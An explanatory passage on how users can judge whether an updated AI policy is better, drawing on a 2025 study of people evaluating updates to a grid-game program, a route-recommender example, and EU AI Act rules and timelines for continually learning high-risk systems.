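Users' impressions are a weak check on an update unless users see where the old and new versions differ. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked 280 people to correct a program that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds, the system selected the ready-made policy that best matched the person's corrections. Participants knew how the game awarded points, and the researchers had warned them that updates could make the program worse.

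One group received only a notice of each update. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The comparison used the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

In the notice-only group, which got every update automatically, 65% of updates improved the average score across 18 boards. When an update lowered that average, people who saw the most revealing board made the right choice 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected were right only 42.0% of the time, worse than guessing. These two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations.

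The corrected board was better for judging improvement on that board alone. When an update had helped there, people who saw the corrected board chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the most revealing board. Similarly, a commuter who complains about a toll road could see it disappear from the next recommendation and conclude that the update worked, even if the policy now gives worse advice on other trips.

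A navigation service could show testers the trips on which the old and new versions differ most. It would have to choose those trips using estimates, whereas the researchers could find the most revealing board because they knew every policy's true score. Extreme examples may also be rare, so testers should see how often such trips occur. Real routes are harder to judge than this game, where everyone had the same scoring rule.

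### Legal duties for systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act regulates feedback loops, but only in systems that the law classes as high-risk. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must address any such loops with appropriate measures (European Commission, *Article 15*).

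A recommender that shows mostly route A and then trains on the responses has a feedback loop. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such loops can change the data a model receives so that it no longer resembles the training data. Under the Act, developers are also expected to monitor high-risk systems after release. The European Commission's *Recital 155* gives the risks from systems that keep learning as one reason.

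An ordinary navigation app probably falls outside these rules. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Annex III of the EU AI Act covers road-traffic AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the infrastructure. In draft examples, the European Commission reasons that a system that adjusts traffic lights directly affects safety, while a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly changing traffic management does not. None of the road-traffic examples is a route recommender.

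Whether a route recommender is high-risk could depend on its purpose. A road authority's evacuation planner has a stronger safety role than a commuter app. Annex III separately lists AI that evaluates workers or allocates tasks based on their behaviour, which could cover a delivery platform's system. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as machinery, that EU safety law already regulates.

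The Commission's guidance is still a draft. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission published it in May 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules were postponed partly because technical standards were delayed. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.
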